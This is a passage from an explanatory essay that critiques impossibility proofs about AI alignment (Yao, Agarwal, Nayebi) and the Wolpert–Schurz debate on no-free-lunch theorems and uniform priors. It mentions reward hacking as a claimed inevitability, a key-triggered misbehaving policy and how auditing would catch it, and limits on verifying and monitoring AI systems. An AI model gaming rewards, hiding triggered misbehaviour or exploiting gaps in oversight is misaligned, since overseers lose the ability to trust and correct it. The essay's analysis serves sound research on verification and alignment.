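Yao then offers a series of theorems as confirmation, including a counting argument. If a system can represent N distinct behaviours and only one is safe, the safe fraction is 1/N. There are 2^m possible inputs of m bits, and so 2^(2^m) functions that answer yes or no to each. If only one of these functions is safe, the safe fraction is 2^(−2^m), which is about 10⁻³⁰⁸ for m = 10. But the proof uses m in two senses. The paper defines m as the number of inputs, not the number of bits in an input, and ten inputs allow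 only 1,024 functions.

If m is measured in bits, the arithmetic is right. But the count involves no data or learner, and it covers only one world because it fixes which function is safe. It gives equal weight to the functions a network could compute, so it doesn't show that safety is hard to reach unless training picks a function at random.

Yao's example of the single safe function outputs 0 for every input. It is as rare as any other function, but a programmer can write it in one line.

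The same counting argument applies to anything else a network learns. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are 2^(2^784) ways to sort such images into 3s and everything else, and the way people would sort them is one of these. Small networks trained on 60,000 examples still get more than 99 per cent of new digits right.

A simpler case shows that a target can be rare among all possible functions and still be easy to learn. Let the target be "answer yes if the first of the ten bits is 1", again one function among 2¹⁰²⁴. Suppose a learner considers only 20 rules, each of which copies or reverses a single bit. A random example eliminates each rule about the other nine bits with probability 1/2, and it always eliminates the rule that reverses the first bit. After 15 examples, the chance that any wrong rule survives is at most 18/2¹⁵, less than one in a thousand.

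Allowing for approximation hardly changes the count, so it doesn't help a defender of the count to answer that networks learn digits only approximately, whereas safety has to be exact. About 2⁷⁸ functions on ten bits differ from a given target on at most ten of the 1,024 inputs, which is roughly 2⁻⁹⁴⁶ of all such functions. If such rarity were an obstacle, approximate learning would fail too.

Yao also drew 50,000 linear policies at random and found that 0.372 per cent of them had a hazard probability below 0.01. Random sampling, with no training, therefore found an acceptable policy about once in every 270 tries, although the paper presents the result as evidence that such policies are extremely rare.

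A geometric version of the claim is that robustly safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting has no chance of being safe. But the proof relies on a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and continuity implies the opposite. If one setting has a margin above the required minimum, so do all settings close enough to it, and together they fill a region of positive volume.

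A further theorem is meant to extend such results from perfect safety to any tolerated error rate, but its proof reverses an inclusion by treating the policies with a larger permitted error as a subset of those with a smaller one. If the theorem were true, the set of policies with an error rate of at most 100 per cent, which contains every policy, would be negligible.

### A policy for every list of techniques

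Yao's diagonal argument is closer in form to the claim that no alignment method always works. Let A₁, A₂, … be a list of alignment techniques, each of which takes a policy and returns a modified one, and let π_safe be a policy known to be safe. Yao constructs a policy π* whose inputs have the form (i, y), where i picks out a technique and y is ordinary data. On such an input, π* computes what A_i(π_safe) would do with y, then acts unsafely if that behavior is safe and safely if it is unsafe. Yao concludes that no technique on the list makes π* safe.

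That conclusion does not follow. Suppose the list has a single technique, which replaces any policy it receives with π_safe. Since A₁(π_safe) is safe, π* is unsafe on every input (1, y). But applying A₁ to π* gives π_safe, which is safe everywhere. The construction makes π* disagree with A_k(π_safe), whereas the theorem requires A_k(π*) to be unsafe.

A technique that replaces every system with a harmless default is useless in practice, so a repaired theorem would have to cover only techniques that preserve a system's abilities. Yao has a separate theorem with this restriction, in which a secret cryptographic key controls when a policy misbehaves. Yao claims that checking the policy after applying such a technique is as hard as breaking the cryptography. However, the policy in the proof misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so if the misbehavior survives the technique, an auditor would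 need only about two random tests on average to find it.

Even a sound diagonal argument would be a computability result, which falls in Brcic and Yampolskiy's deductive category. It would apply across systems, with the standard of harm held fixed, and it would not show whether training ever produces a policy like π*.

Two other theorems in the preprint are correct but modest. One is that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but causes a catastrophe on an untested input. An example is a policy that behaves safely on every other input. This resembles the no-universal-learner theorem, except that the uncertainty is about the system rather than about what counts as harm. The other theorem is that the number of samples needed to observe a disaster of probability p grows as 1/p. For example, 10,000 random cases have about a 1 per cent chance of including a one-in-a-million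 event. Neither theorem rules out searching for dangerous cases or looking inside the system.

Yao also proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, so most computer scientists would expect that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The proof turns any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a policy that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy is therefore perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true under all 2^m assignments, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem. The result concerns the worst case, so many particular systems may still be quick to verify, and engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify.

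The hardness proof also covers only error rates below 2^(−m), which is less than one bad input in the whole input space. For 100-bit inputs, the limit is about one in 10³⁰. Yao argues that the proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system, but the limit falls as inputs get longer, and one in a billion is already above it at 30 bits. Random testing can estimate error rates of about one in a billion, at least for inputs that no adversary has chosen. Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that capable systems would seek them out.

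### Two systems at 0.04 and 0.06

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), also a single-author preprint, treats verification more carefully. Agarwal considers a verifier that receives a system and declares it aligned or misaligned. The verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties for all systems.

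The paper's running example is a family of systems that take a number x between 0 and 1. Each system has a threshold θ and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. A system's score is the fraction of the interval on which it outputs 1, and it counts as aligned if its score is at least 0.95, so θ must be at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 has a score of 0.96 and is aligned, while the one with θ = 0.06 has a score of 0.94 and is not. Their outputs differ only for x between 0.04 and 0.06.

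If the verifier tests x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both systems output 1 every time. The verifier must therefore give them the same verdict, which makes it unsound if it certifies both and incomplete if it rejects both. Agarwal generalises this with a pigeonhole argument. Any n test points leave a gap of width at least 1/(n + 1), and if the threshold between aligned and misaligned systems is in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject aligned systems across a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, which is 0.05 for nine tests.

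The example depends on a verifier that chooses its tests badly. A single test at x = 0.05 gives the right verdict on every system in the family except the one with θ exactly 0.05. The general bound assumes that the test points are fixed in advance and the line is then drawn to suit them. A verifier that chooses each test based on the previous result can halve the range of possible thresholds each time, so nine tests locate θ within an interval of width 1/512.

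The verifier also does not need to test anything, because Agarwal's definition gives it the system itself, so it can compare θ with 0.05 directly. The proof that soundness and tractability rule out completeness counts only the inputs a verifier tries, so it establishes a limit on finite testing by verifiers that have access only to outputs.

The other half of the argument covers verifiers that inspect a system's internals. For standard feedforward networks, verifying even simple properties is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on every network. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Agarwal applies Rice's theorem, which rules out any sound and complete verifier. Deployed language models have finite memory and precision, and Agarwal accepts that only the hardness result applies to them.

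These computational results cover all systems of a given type, with the alignment standard fixed, and leave room for proofs about particular systems. Agarwal's example of real certainty is a sorting algorithm, which people trust because they can prove that its output is always in order. Rice's theorem also applies to sorting, since no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. Programmers get their proofs by writing programs they know how to prove correct.

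Agarwal also shows that any two of the three properties are achievable together, as the next table sets out.

| Property given up | Tools | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou | Correct verdicts on simple specifications over bounded inputs, in a time that can grow exponentially |
| Completeness | Bound propagation, which computes limits that a network's outputs cannot cross | Certified systems meet the specification throughout a stated region, but some good systems go uncertified |
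| Soundness | Reward-model scores, benchmarks and deliberate attempts to provoke failures | Statistical evidence, usually about a stand-in for what overseers want |

To illustrate the second row, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Bound propagation certified this property for sub-regions covering up to 49 per cent of that input square, but was inconclusive for those covering 64 per cent or more. For the whole square, it guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002.

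Agarwal interprets this as the gap that the finite-testing theorem predicts. But bound propagation uses the network's weights to cover infinitely many inputs in one pass, so the theorem's proof does not apply to it. The network also reached only 95 per cent accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may violate the property somewhere in the square. If it does, the verifier was right not to certify it.

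Agarwal's practical advice doesn't depend on these details. It is that anyone who makes a safety claim should state which property they have given up, which inputs and specification the claim covers, and what falls outside it. For an alignment guarantee, this amounts to specifying the set W.

### What agreement costs

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, AAAI 2026) uses the phrase "No-Free-Lunch" to describe the overhead of reaching agreement. In its setting, N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M objectives. For each objective, they exchange messages until their estimates of its value differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The agents are honest and rational, and they may have unlimited computing power.

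Nayebi states that for some objectives and starting beliefs, the number of bits the agents must exchange grows at least as fast as M × N² × log(1/ε). He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025, earlier version) proves a lower bound on how much agents must communicate to agree. Each agent privately holds a whole number drawn uniformly from a long range, and the objective is the scaled sum of these numbers. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, their estimates of the objective end up within ε of each other with probability at most 2ε × 2^t. To agree this closely with probability at least 1 − δ, they therefore need at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits, or about 5.6 bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The proof then multiplies this bound by the number of pairs of agents and the number of objectives.

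Multiplying by the number of pairs is a mistake, because the same bits can serve many pairs. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, and the proof's count gives more than 27,000 bits per objective. But 99 agents could each send their rounded number to the remaining agent, which would add up all the numbers and send the total back to each of them. With 14 bits per message, the rounding errors stay within the tolerance, and the 198 messages take 2,772 bits. The proof therefore does not support growth with the square of N, though growth with M is more plausible.

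The number of bits required is also small unless M or N is very large. Even by the proof's count, ten agents with 1,000 objectives would need about 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes. Nayebi notes that the bound becomes exponential when there are exponentially many distinct objectives.

Nayebi's bound is for a worst case, and he also proves that agreement is always achievable. Agents who start with different beliefs can reach it after on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states in the largest task. Fifty yes-or-no features give about 10¹⁵ states, so this could be far too many messages, but it is an upper limit on what agreement requires. D enters his lower bounds on communication only for a restricted class of protocols, in which each bit can shift beliefs by only a limited factor and the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs.

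For agents with limited computing power, he calculates a figure far greater than the number of atoms in the universe, even for two agents and one task. That figure also comes from an upper bound for one protocol, in which the agents simulate ideal reasoners, so it does not show that every way of reaching agreement would take so long.

A result about sampling gives firmer support to Nayebi's claim that reward hacking is inevitable in large task spaces. Reward hacking is the exploitation of gaps between the reward a system receives and what its designers meant. If two agents' beliefs differ by only a small amount ν, a protocol that relies on sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. This result holds for specially constructed cases, and Yao describes the same difficulty with rare events. Oversight that samples uniformly will miss rare disasters, and Nayebi recommends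 concentrating oversight on the parts of a task where failure would matter most.

Nayebi's use of the phrase "No-Free-Lunch" fits in one respect. The proof treats the M objectives as unrelated, so agreement on one does not help with agreement on the next, just as verdicts on six kinds of request give no information about the other four when all worlds are equally probable. He therefore recommends compressing the objectives and looking for a small set of values that people can agree on. If people's answers to 1,000 questions about acceptable behaviour follow from their answers to five, agreeing on the five is enough.

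## Whether all worlds deserve equal weight

Agreement on five questions can settle a thousand only if people's answers to different questions are connected. Giving all worlds equal weight rules out any such connection. An objector who argues from our ignorance of which worlds are likely therefore has to defend the strong claim that nobody is entitled to treat worlds with connected answers as more probable than worlds with unconnected ones.

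### Wolpert's argument from ignorance

Wolpert has defended something close to this claim since 1992. In the earliest version, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he pointed out that nobody can rule out a "maximum-entropy universe" before seeing any evidence, and concluded that a priori reasoning alone cannot show how to generalise. This is hard to dispute, because we can suppose without contradiction that a coin toss decides whether each new kind of request is acceptable.

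Wolpert argued in 1996 that a departure from equal weights could favour method B as easily as method A, so it is not enough to reply that the true distribution is not uniform. He concluded that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true distribution suits it.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, shows that a single distribution can make anti-cross-validation do better than a coin toss and cross-validation do worse. In the example of the two scientists who generalised from six bad bowls, cross-validation is never wrong about the untasted kinds if World 1, where every bowl is bad, has all the weight. If World 4, where both untasted kinds are good, has all the weight, cross-validation is always wrong about them and anti-cross-validation is always right.

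Both of these distributions are far from uniform, so knowing that the real distribution is not uniform does not help anyone choose between them. The six tasted bowls do not help either, because both worlds produce the same record. Wolpert makes the same point about science as a whole. Two universes can produce identical experimental results up to now and still differ in which of two opposite theories predicts well from now on.

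Assuming that the world is orderly is not enough, because a prediction rule can succeed on one regular history and fail on another. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf and one of Wolpert's main critics, gives examples in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019). A rule that predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far, and guesses T when there is a tie, is right every day in TTTT… and wrong every day in NTNTNT…. The rule that always predicts the opposite is right every day in NTNTNT…. A rule that looks at days in pairs can learn this alternating history, but it fails completely in TNNTTNNT…, which is just as regular. Rules that use longer blocks run into the same problem with longer patterns.

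### Certain of disorder

Equal weights imply definite predictions, although they may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. In Schurz's version of the theorem, the number of days on which a rule is right has the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. Every rule therefore has a more than 99.8 per cent chance of being right on between 450 and 550 of 1,000 days. Over an endless sequence of days, each rule's success rate tends to one half with probability 1.

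Rao, Gordon and Spears made this objection in 1995. They wrote, in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, that equal weights are "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". George Boole had already noted in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is independently as likely to be black as white, you learn nothing about the undrawn balls by drawing some and putting them back.

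Schurz (2017), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction*, calls the theorem a radicalised version of David Hume's scepticism. Hume, an eighteenth-century philosopher, asked what could justify inferring the future from the past. But Schurz thinks that people who give all possible worlds equal weight are themselves dogmatic, because they are certain, before any experience, that the world is irregular.

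Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, points out that equal weights give a total probability of zero to the uncountably many endless histories in which intelligent prediction can succeed. This is awkward for premise 3, because an objector who refused to leave out any world has in effect left out every world in which learning works.

Giving all worlds equal weight doesn't support optimism either. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2015 that inductive methods are reliable because far more histories are friendly to induction than unfriendly to it. Schurz showed in 2019 that there are equally many of each.

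Few people act as if all possible worlds deserve equal weight. Someone who did would pay nothing for training data. If they also gave equal weight to every way an AI system might behave, they would fear a system that had caused harm in all of its 1,000 tests no more than one that had caused harm in none.

Wolpert replies that the theorems don't require anyone to believe all worlds are equally likely. In his 2021 paper he describes them as a mathematical tool for comparing learners, and he calls it a "category error" to read any assumption about the state of our knowledge into them. Schurz answers that summing a method's results over all worlds is the same calculation as averaging them, and so the same as taking an expectation under equal weights.

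Both sides have a point. The theorem states only that two sums are equal, which is true whether or not anyone believes that all worlds deserve equal weight. But concluding from this that there is no reason to prefer one method to the other requires assuming that each world in the sum matters equally to the person choosing. The strong conclusion about alignment methods depends on that inference, so Wolpert can't avoid the assumption without giving up the conclusion.

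### Distributions over distributions

Wolpert's other defence uses his result that methods also perform equally well when every distribution over worlds counts equally. He concludes that the uniform distribution is the average one rather than a strange special case.

Schurz considers this effectively a uniform distribution. His example is a single event that happens with unknown probability p. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the expected probability of the event is 1/2, the same as if we had assumed 1/2 at the start.

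The example establishes less than Schurz needs, because it covers only one event. Suppose the same unknown p governs every bowl of oatmeal. The first bowl is then tasty with probability 1/2. If it is tasty, that is evidence that p is high, and the probability that the second is tasty rises to 2/3. After two tasty bowls, the probability that the third is tasty is 3/4. Over three days, every number of tasty bowls from zero to three is equally probable, so TTT and NNN have probability 1/4 each, and the other six histories have 1/12 each. The three rules from the first oatmeal table no longer tie.

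| Rule | Average error if every history is equally probable | Average error if every number of tasty bowls is equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess T | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guess T, then repeat yesterday | 1/2 | 7/18 |
| Guess T, then the opposite of yesterday | 1/2 | 11/18 |

Wolpert's theorem avoids this result because it averages over every distribution on complete histories, including those in which the days are related in strange ways. By symmetry, each history then has an average probability of 1/8. So Schurz is right about Wolpert's theorem, though his example does not show it.

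The table also shows that ignorance does not determine the weights. Giving every history equal weight and giving every frequency of tasty oats equal weight both seem like modest ways to express ignorance, but the first makes learning impossible and the second makes it easy.

Wolpert takes Schurz to recommend giving equal weight to frequencies. He objects that statistical physics gives equal weight to detailed patterns instead, with great experimental success. Schurz denies that he recommends either weighting. He adds that physics is about how often things happen in nature, whereas a prior distribution, as philosophers use the term, represents what someone should believe before having any evidence.

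If a critic says that some distributions are more plausible than others, Wolpert can move up another level and average over all ways of ranking their plausibility. The result will again be a tie, as he predicts when he writes that "the math responds the same way". Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same worry applies at each new level. Moving up does not help, because the tie at each level results from the equal weights assigned at that level.

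A commenter on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an explanatory post on LessWrong, suggests a way to avoid the regress. If every policy does equally well in a uniform world, the possibility of being in one should have no influence on which policy to choose. To put this in symbols, suppose someone gives probability c to the uniform case, and suppose that methods A and B have expected errors e_A and e_B otherwise. Then:

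> expected error of A − expected error of B = (1 − c)(e_A − e_B)

Allowing for the uniform case shrinks the difference in expected error between two methods but never reverses it. In the earlier example, if the overseers' wishes are connected, copying their verdict on a related request errs 10 per cent of the time and reversing it errs 90 per cent of the time. With c = 0.99, the expected errors are 49.6 and 50.4 per cent, and copying remains better for any c below 1. So Wolpert's 1992 observation that nobody can rule out a maximum-entropy universe gives no reason to treat alignment methods as equally good.

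The methods tie only if the worlds where copying does well are exactly balanced by worlds where reversing does equally well. Logic neither forbids nor requires giving both groups the same weight.

A guarantee is easier to undermine than a ranking. In the example of the ten kinds of request, a method in a uniform world has only a 1/16 chance of getting all four untrained answers right. Someone who gives probability c to the uniform case must therefore put the chance of failure at no less than 15c/16. If c is one in a million, a very strong guarantee is still possible, but not an absolute one.

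### Who has to justify what

The weights in this dispute are probabilities, but it is not obvious how to interpret them. One of the two interpretations Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider is that the weights are degrees of belief, in which case any particular choice of weights needs a defence. They note that philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that logic alone singles out the uniform distribution as the one that represents ignorance.

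The weights might instead be objective chances. Wolpert suggested this in 1996, writing that someone who knew enough about physics and human psychology could in principle calculate the distribution of learning problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that a chance process assigns learning problems, and even less to believe that it does so uniformly. If such a process existed, the claim that it gives all worlds equal weight would be empirical and would need evidence.

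Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that Wolpert's early critics made a tactical mistake by accepting that they had to formally justify a rival distribution, instead of asking Wolpert to justify his own. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities, to be confirmed by further testing of physical theories. Giraud-Carrier and Provost proposed a "weak assumption of machine learning", that the process that presents us with problems is not uniform. Wolpert agrees that some algorithms do better in practice for this reason, but he asked for a formal justification.

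Each side seems to bear the burden of defending its own claims. A developer who claims that a system will behave acceptably in untested cases has to defend the assumptions behind that claim, as Wolpert rightly insists. An objector who claims that all alignment methods are equally good, or that a guarantee must cover every logically possible world, has to defend that too. Our ignorance of the true distribution doesn't support either side.

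It is hard to see how the developer could ever fully justify giving some worlds more weight than others. Hume argued that logic cannot show that the future will resemble the past, and that experience cannot show it without assuming it. The no-free-lunch theorems make the first point precise, and the second applies to the usual reply that learning has always worked so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* discusses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's proposal to assume that any hypothesis that fits a large enough set of training examples will also fit the unobserved ones, and notes that critics consider this circular.

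Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found an error in Hume's reasoning. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that all such inferences need the same one. Predicting that the next emerald will be green requires a belief about minerals, and predicting that overseers who refused a fraudulent email in English will refuse it in French requires a belief about overseers, but neither requires a principle about the universe.

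This does not defeat the sceptic, since each belief needs support from another inference, which has its own assumptions. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds this regress less troubling than a single enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter, but they think it is much closer to how people justify conclusions in practice. The difference is considerable for alignment, because someone can ask the overseers about the French email, whereas nobody can check whether nature is uniform.

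### The low-entropy reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, gives the most common answer to no-free-lunch arguments in *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital. According to the article's summary of the theorems, for every universe where an action gains $5, there is another where it loses $5. Yudkowsky accepts this for universes in general but replies that ours is a "low-entropy universe", far more ordered and predictable than one with its atoms placed at random.

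He makes a similar point about computational limits. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary protein is, roughly speaking, computationally intractable, but living things use proteins that fold reliably. People can often choose which cases they face, and the designers of an AI system could likewise limit it to tasks where they know what they want.

As an answer to Wolpert, the reply needs support from evidence, and evidence can supply some of it. Suppose someone starts out 99 per cent sure that overseers' verdicts are random, and gives the other 1 per cent to the hypothesis that each verdict has a 0.9 probability of matching the verdict on a related request. If 20 verdicts in a row then match, the probability that the verdicts are random falls below one in a thousand, because each match is 1.8 times as probable on the second hypothesis as on the first, and 1.8²⁰ is about 127,000.

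But a third hypothesis, that the verdicts match for the first 20 requests and are random afterwards, predicted the 20 matches just as well as lasting order did, so those matches cannot change the odds between the two. Anyone who considers lasting order more probable must have done so before seeing any matches. The low-entropy reply therefore does not refute Wolpert's claim that a priori reasoning leaves the matter open. It does give an excellent reason not to act on equal weights if one accepts, as everyone does in practice, that orderly pasts tend to have orderly futures.

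Yudkowsky counts the second law of thermodynamics as a no-free-lunch theorem that does apply to the real universe, where it rules out perpetual motion machines. Equal weights play a part in the physics behind this law. As Wolpert points out, statistical physics assumes that every detailed arrangement of a system's particles is equally probable, given such facts as its total energy. That assumption has survived a vast number of experiments.

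Equal weights are sometimes correct, and people can find out when. They describe the molecules of a gas in a sealed flask well, so someone who claims to predict individual molecules from a few others deserves suspicion. But they are a poor description of the colour of ravens. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* asks whether anyone who has seen only black ravens finds it equally plausible that the next will be black, white or red.

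The general order of the universe doesn't show whether alignment is a problem with regular structure. Physics could be perfectly regular while people's judgements about AI conduct were erratic, and only measuring those judgements can settle whether they are.

### Proving too much

Yudkowsky's second argument does not require explaining how we know that the world is orderly. Human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem can rule out an intelligence that works at least that well. Someone who uses a no-free-lunch theorem to show that machine intelligence is impossible has "proved too much", because the same reasoning would apply to a human brain considered as a physical system.

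The argument carries over to alignment. People learn from limited examples what their employers, patients or children want, and they often act acceptably in situations that nobody prepared them for. A new nurse does not need to be told separately what is acceptable for every possible patient. If giving all worlds equal weight made it impossible to learn what others find acceptable, nurses could not learn it either.

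The same argument applies to dangerous AI. To carry out a harmful plan, an AI would have to predict how people, computers and institutions would respond in circumstances it had never encountered. If all worlds had equal weight, its predictions would be no better than chance, and it would have no more skill at causing harm than at anything else. An objector who fears capable AI must therefore believe that the world is orderly enough for machines to learn a great deal about it.

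Defenders of the objection could reply that capability can grow because the physical and social world is regular, but alignment cannot because the standard of acceptable conduct is irregular. This position is consistent. It gives equal weight only to worlds that agree on all the facts and differ about what overseers would accept. But it is a specific claim about human judgement, and the example of the nurse counts against it. A capable system could presumably predict what people will object to, since it has to plan around their objections. Whether it would act on those predictions is a separate problem that has nothing to do with no-free-lunch theorems.

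The charge shows only that success is possible, not that anyone can guarantee it. Nobody has a guarantee that a nurse would do well in every logically possible world. The weak conclusion that no alignment method works in every world therefore still holds, but it applies equally to nurses, bridges and vaccines, which people rely on without demanding such guarantees. Human competence is also evidence only about conditions similar to those in which people have been competent, and an AI system much more capable than its overseers could bring about very different conditions.

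In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares no-free-lunch arguments to the creationist claim that proteins could not have evolved because working ones are such a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Both arguments fail because neither the proteins that evolve nor the problems engineers work on are drawn at random. According to Gyges, Yudkowsky himself and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the same mistake when they argue that an AI system is very unlikely to have our goals because the number of possible goals is enormous.

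The comparison is fair wherever a writer treats the size of a space of goals as if it were a probability. It doesn't apply to the weaker claim that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, which Gyges accepts as roughly correct. The comparison shows that counting the wrong goals can't show that training will miss the right ones, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

### The same dispute about general intelligence

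People have also used the theorems to argue that general intelligence is impossible. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, did so in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He argued that no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, so intelligence is always specialised, and human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human.

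Yudkowsky responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* refers readers to this reply and to the Arbital article, and summarizes both as saying that making plans or inventing technology in the real world is very different from identifying a function that someone generated by rolling dice. The post also describes an AI system that prints out brilliant scientific papers every few minutes, and then the same system thinking a thousand times faster, both of which are compatible with the theorems.

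Chollet is right that every learner is specialised, but the specialism can be extremely broad. The post's author suggests in a comment that an intelligence might be effective in any universe with stable local laws. Humans, whose ancestors needed to find food and get along with each other, can do organic chemistry and have landed on the Moon. Being specialised in this sense puts no useful limit on what a system can do. An alignment method that worked wherever people's wishes were reasonably stable would also be specialised, but that would be no great defect.

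In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a more technical argument. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* claims to prove that achieving human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. They argue that even an engineer with ideal data, free to use any learning method, could not find a program that matches human behaviour noticeably better than chance with any feasible amount of computation. Gyges reports their estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations.

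Gyges objects that nearly all of those situations are nonsense that no sensible program would need to consider, and that similar reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect. This is a good reply to the argument from the number of situations, but the formal proof is a result in complexity theory and does not depend on counting them. It shows that a method able to solve the learning problem in general could also solve a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

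Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), points out that the intractability proof lets the distribution of situations and responses be arbitrary, so nothing in it is specific to human behaviour. For example, a person could answer every yes-or-no question by looking up the next digit of a strong cipher's output. A short program generates these answers, but no feasible amount of learning from examples would reveal it. A method that must work for every possible distribution would have to imitate this person too.

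The proof needs only a worst-case distribution to reach its conclusion and never gives all distributions equal weight. It misses its target because real people's answers don't follow that worst-case distribution. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of the inductive biases of particular learning systems.

An intractability proof for alignment would have the same problem. If it covered every pattern of verdicts that overseers could give, it would include overseers who used a cipher. To show that alignment is intractable for actual overseers, the proof would have to establish something about how their verdicts are related.

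## How far real problems and trained networks are from uniform

How overseers' verdicts on different requests relate to each other is an empirical question, as it is for any set of right answers. Researchers have measured how far real data and trained networks depart from what a uniform distribution would imply. Most measure order by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object.

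### Strings that no program can shorten

A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a very short program prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because any program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole record.

"Almost certainly" comes from a count. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program is also a string of bits, and fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs have a length of n − k bits or less. Each program outputs at most one string. If every string x of n bits is equally probable, and K(x) is its complexity, then:

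> P( K(x) ≤ n − k ) ≤ 2^(1−k)

At most one string in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits, and at most about 1.6 in 10³⁰ by 100 bits. These limits are the same whether the string is 200 bits long or a million.

Once the inputs are put in a fixed order, a world with yes-or-no answers is a string of this kind. Suppose an assistant may receive 1,000 kinds of request. In at most 1.6 in 10³⁰ of the possible worlds can a program of 900 bits or less output what the overseers want. A uniform distribution over worlds therefore puts almost all its probability on worlds where the shortest description of the overseers' wishes is nearly as long as a complete list of them.

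### A theorem about short classifiers

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Micah Goldblum and three colleagues at New York University, turns this count into a theorem about classifiers. A dataset has n examples, each with a random label from C equally probable classes. A classifier p gives every label a probability, and its cross entropy CE(p) is the average of −ln(probability it gave to the correct label). Lower is better, and a classifier that divides its probability evenly scores ln C. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p then satisfies:

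> CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × ( K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c )

Here c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

The proof uses the classifier to compress the labels. Someone who has the inputs and the classifier can record each label in about −log₂(probability of that label) bits, because a good code uses few bits for labels the classifier predicts confidently. Those bits and the classifier together fully describe the labels. Random labels almost never have a description much shorter than a plain list, so a short classifier cannot predict them well.

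For a million random yes-or-no labels, uniform guessing has a cross entropy of ln C = 0.693 per label. The probability that any classifier specified by a 100,000-bit program gets below 0.62 on those labels is at most one in a million. The bound does not rule out a low cross entropy for a classifier of a million bits, because it can store every label.

Unlike Wolpert's theorem, which concerns average error on unseen inputs, this one concerns the fit to labels already in the dataset, and it holds for almost every uniformly random dataset. Therefore, if a short classifier does much better than chance on a large dataset, either the labels did not come from the uniform distribution or something extremely improbable has happened.

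### Real labels compress

Goldblum and colleagues first compressed input data with the standard tool bzip2. Counting the decompression program, a collection of Amazon reviews came to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. If all datasets of the original size were equally probable, the chance of compressing the reviews this far would be below 10 to the power of minus 1.29 billion. But this doesn't count against the equal-average theorem, which allows any distribution of inputs.

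Their tests on labels do bear on it. They took tables of data from OpenML, a public repository, and discarded examples until all classes were equally common, so that any compression of the labels could not come from unequal classes. They trained a small network to predict the labels, adjusting only 250 to 2,000 numbers, which they stored at low precision. Then they added up the length of the labels encoded using the network's predictions, the length of the stored numbers, and about 2.5 kilobytes of code for the architecture and the decoder. On most of the tables, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

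The test is conservative. The code alone takes 20,000 bits, so a table with 10,000 yes-or-no labels would fail no matter how simple the rule behind its labels. If a table passes with a net saving of only 100 bits, the probability that uniform labels would produce that result is at most 1.6 in 10³⁰.

### Image networks on airline delays

Wolpert could accept all this, since knowing that the distribution is not uniform does not tell us which learner suits the data. A more informative question is whether one inductive bias works in domains its designers never had in mind.

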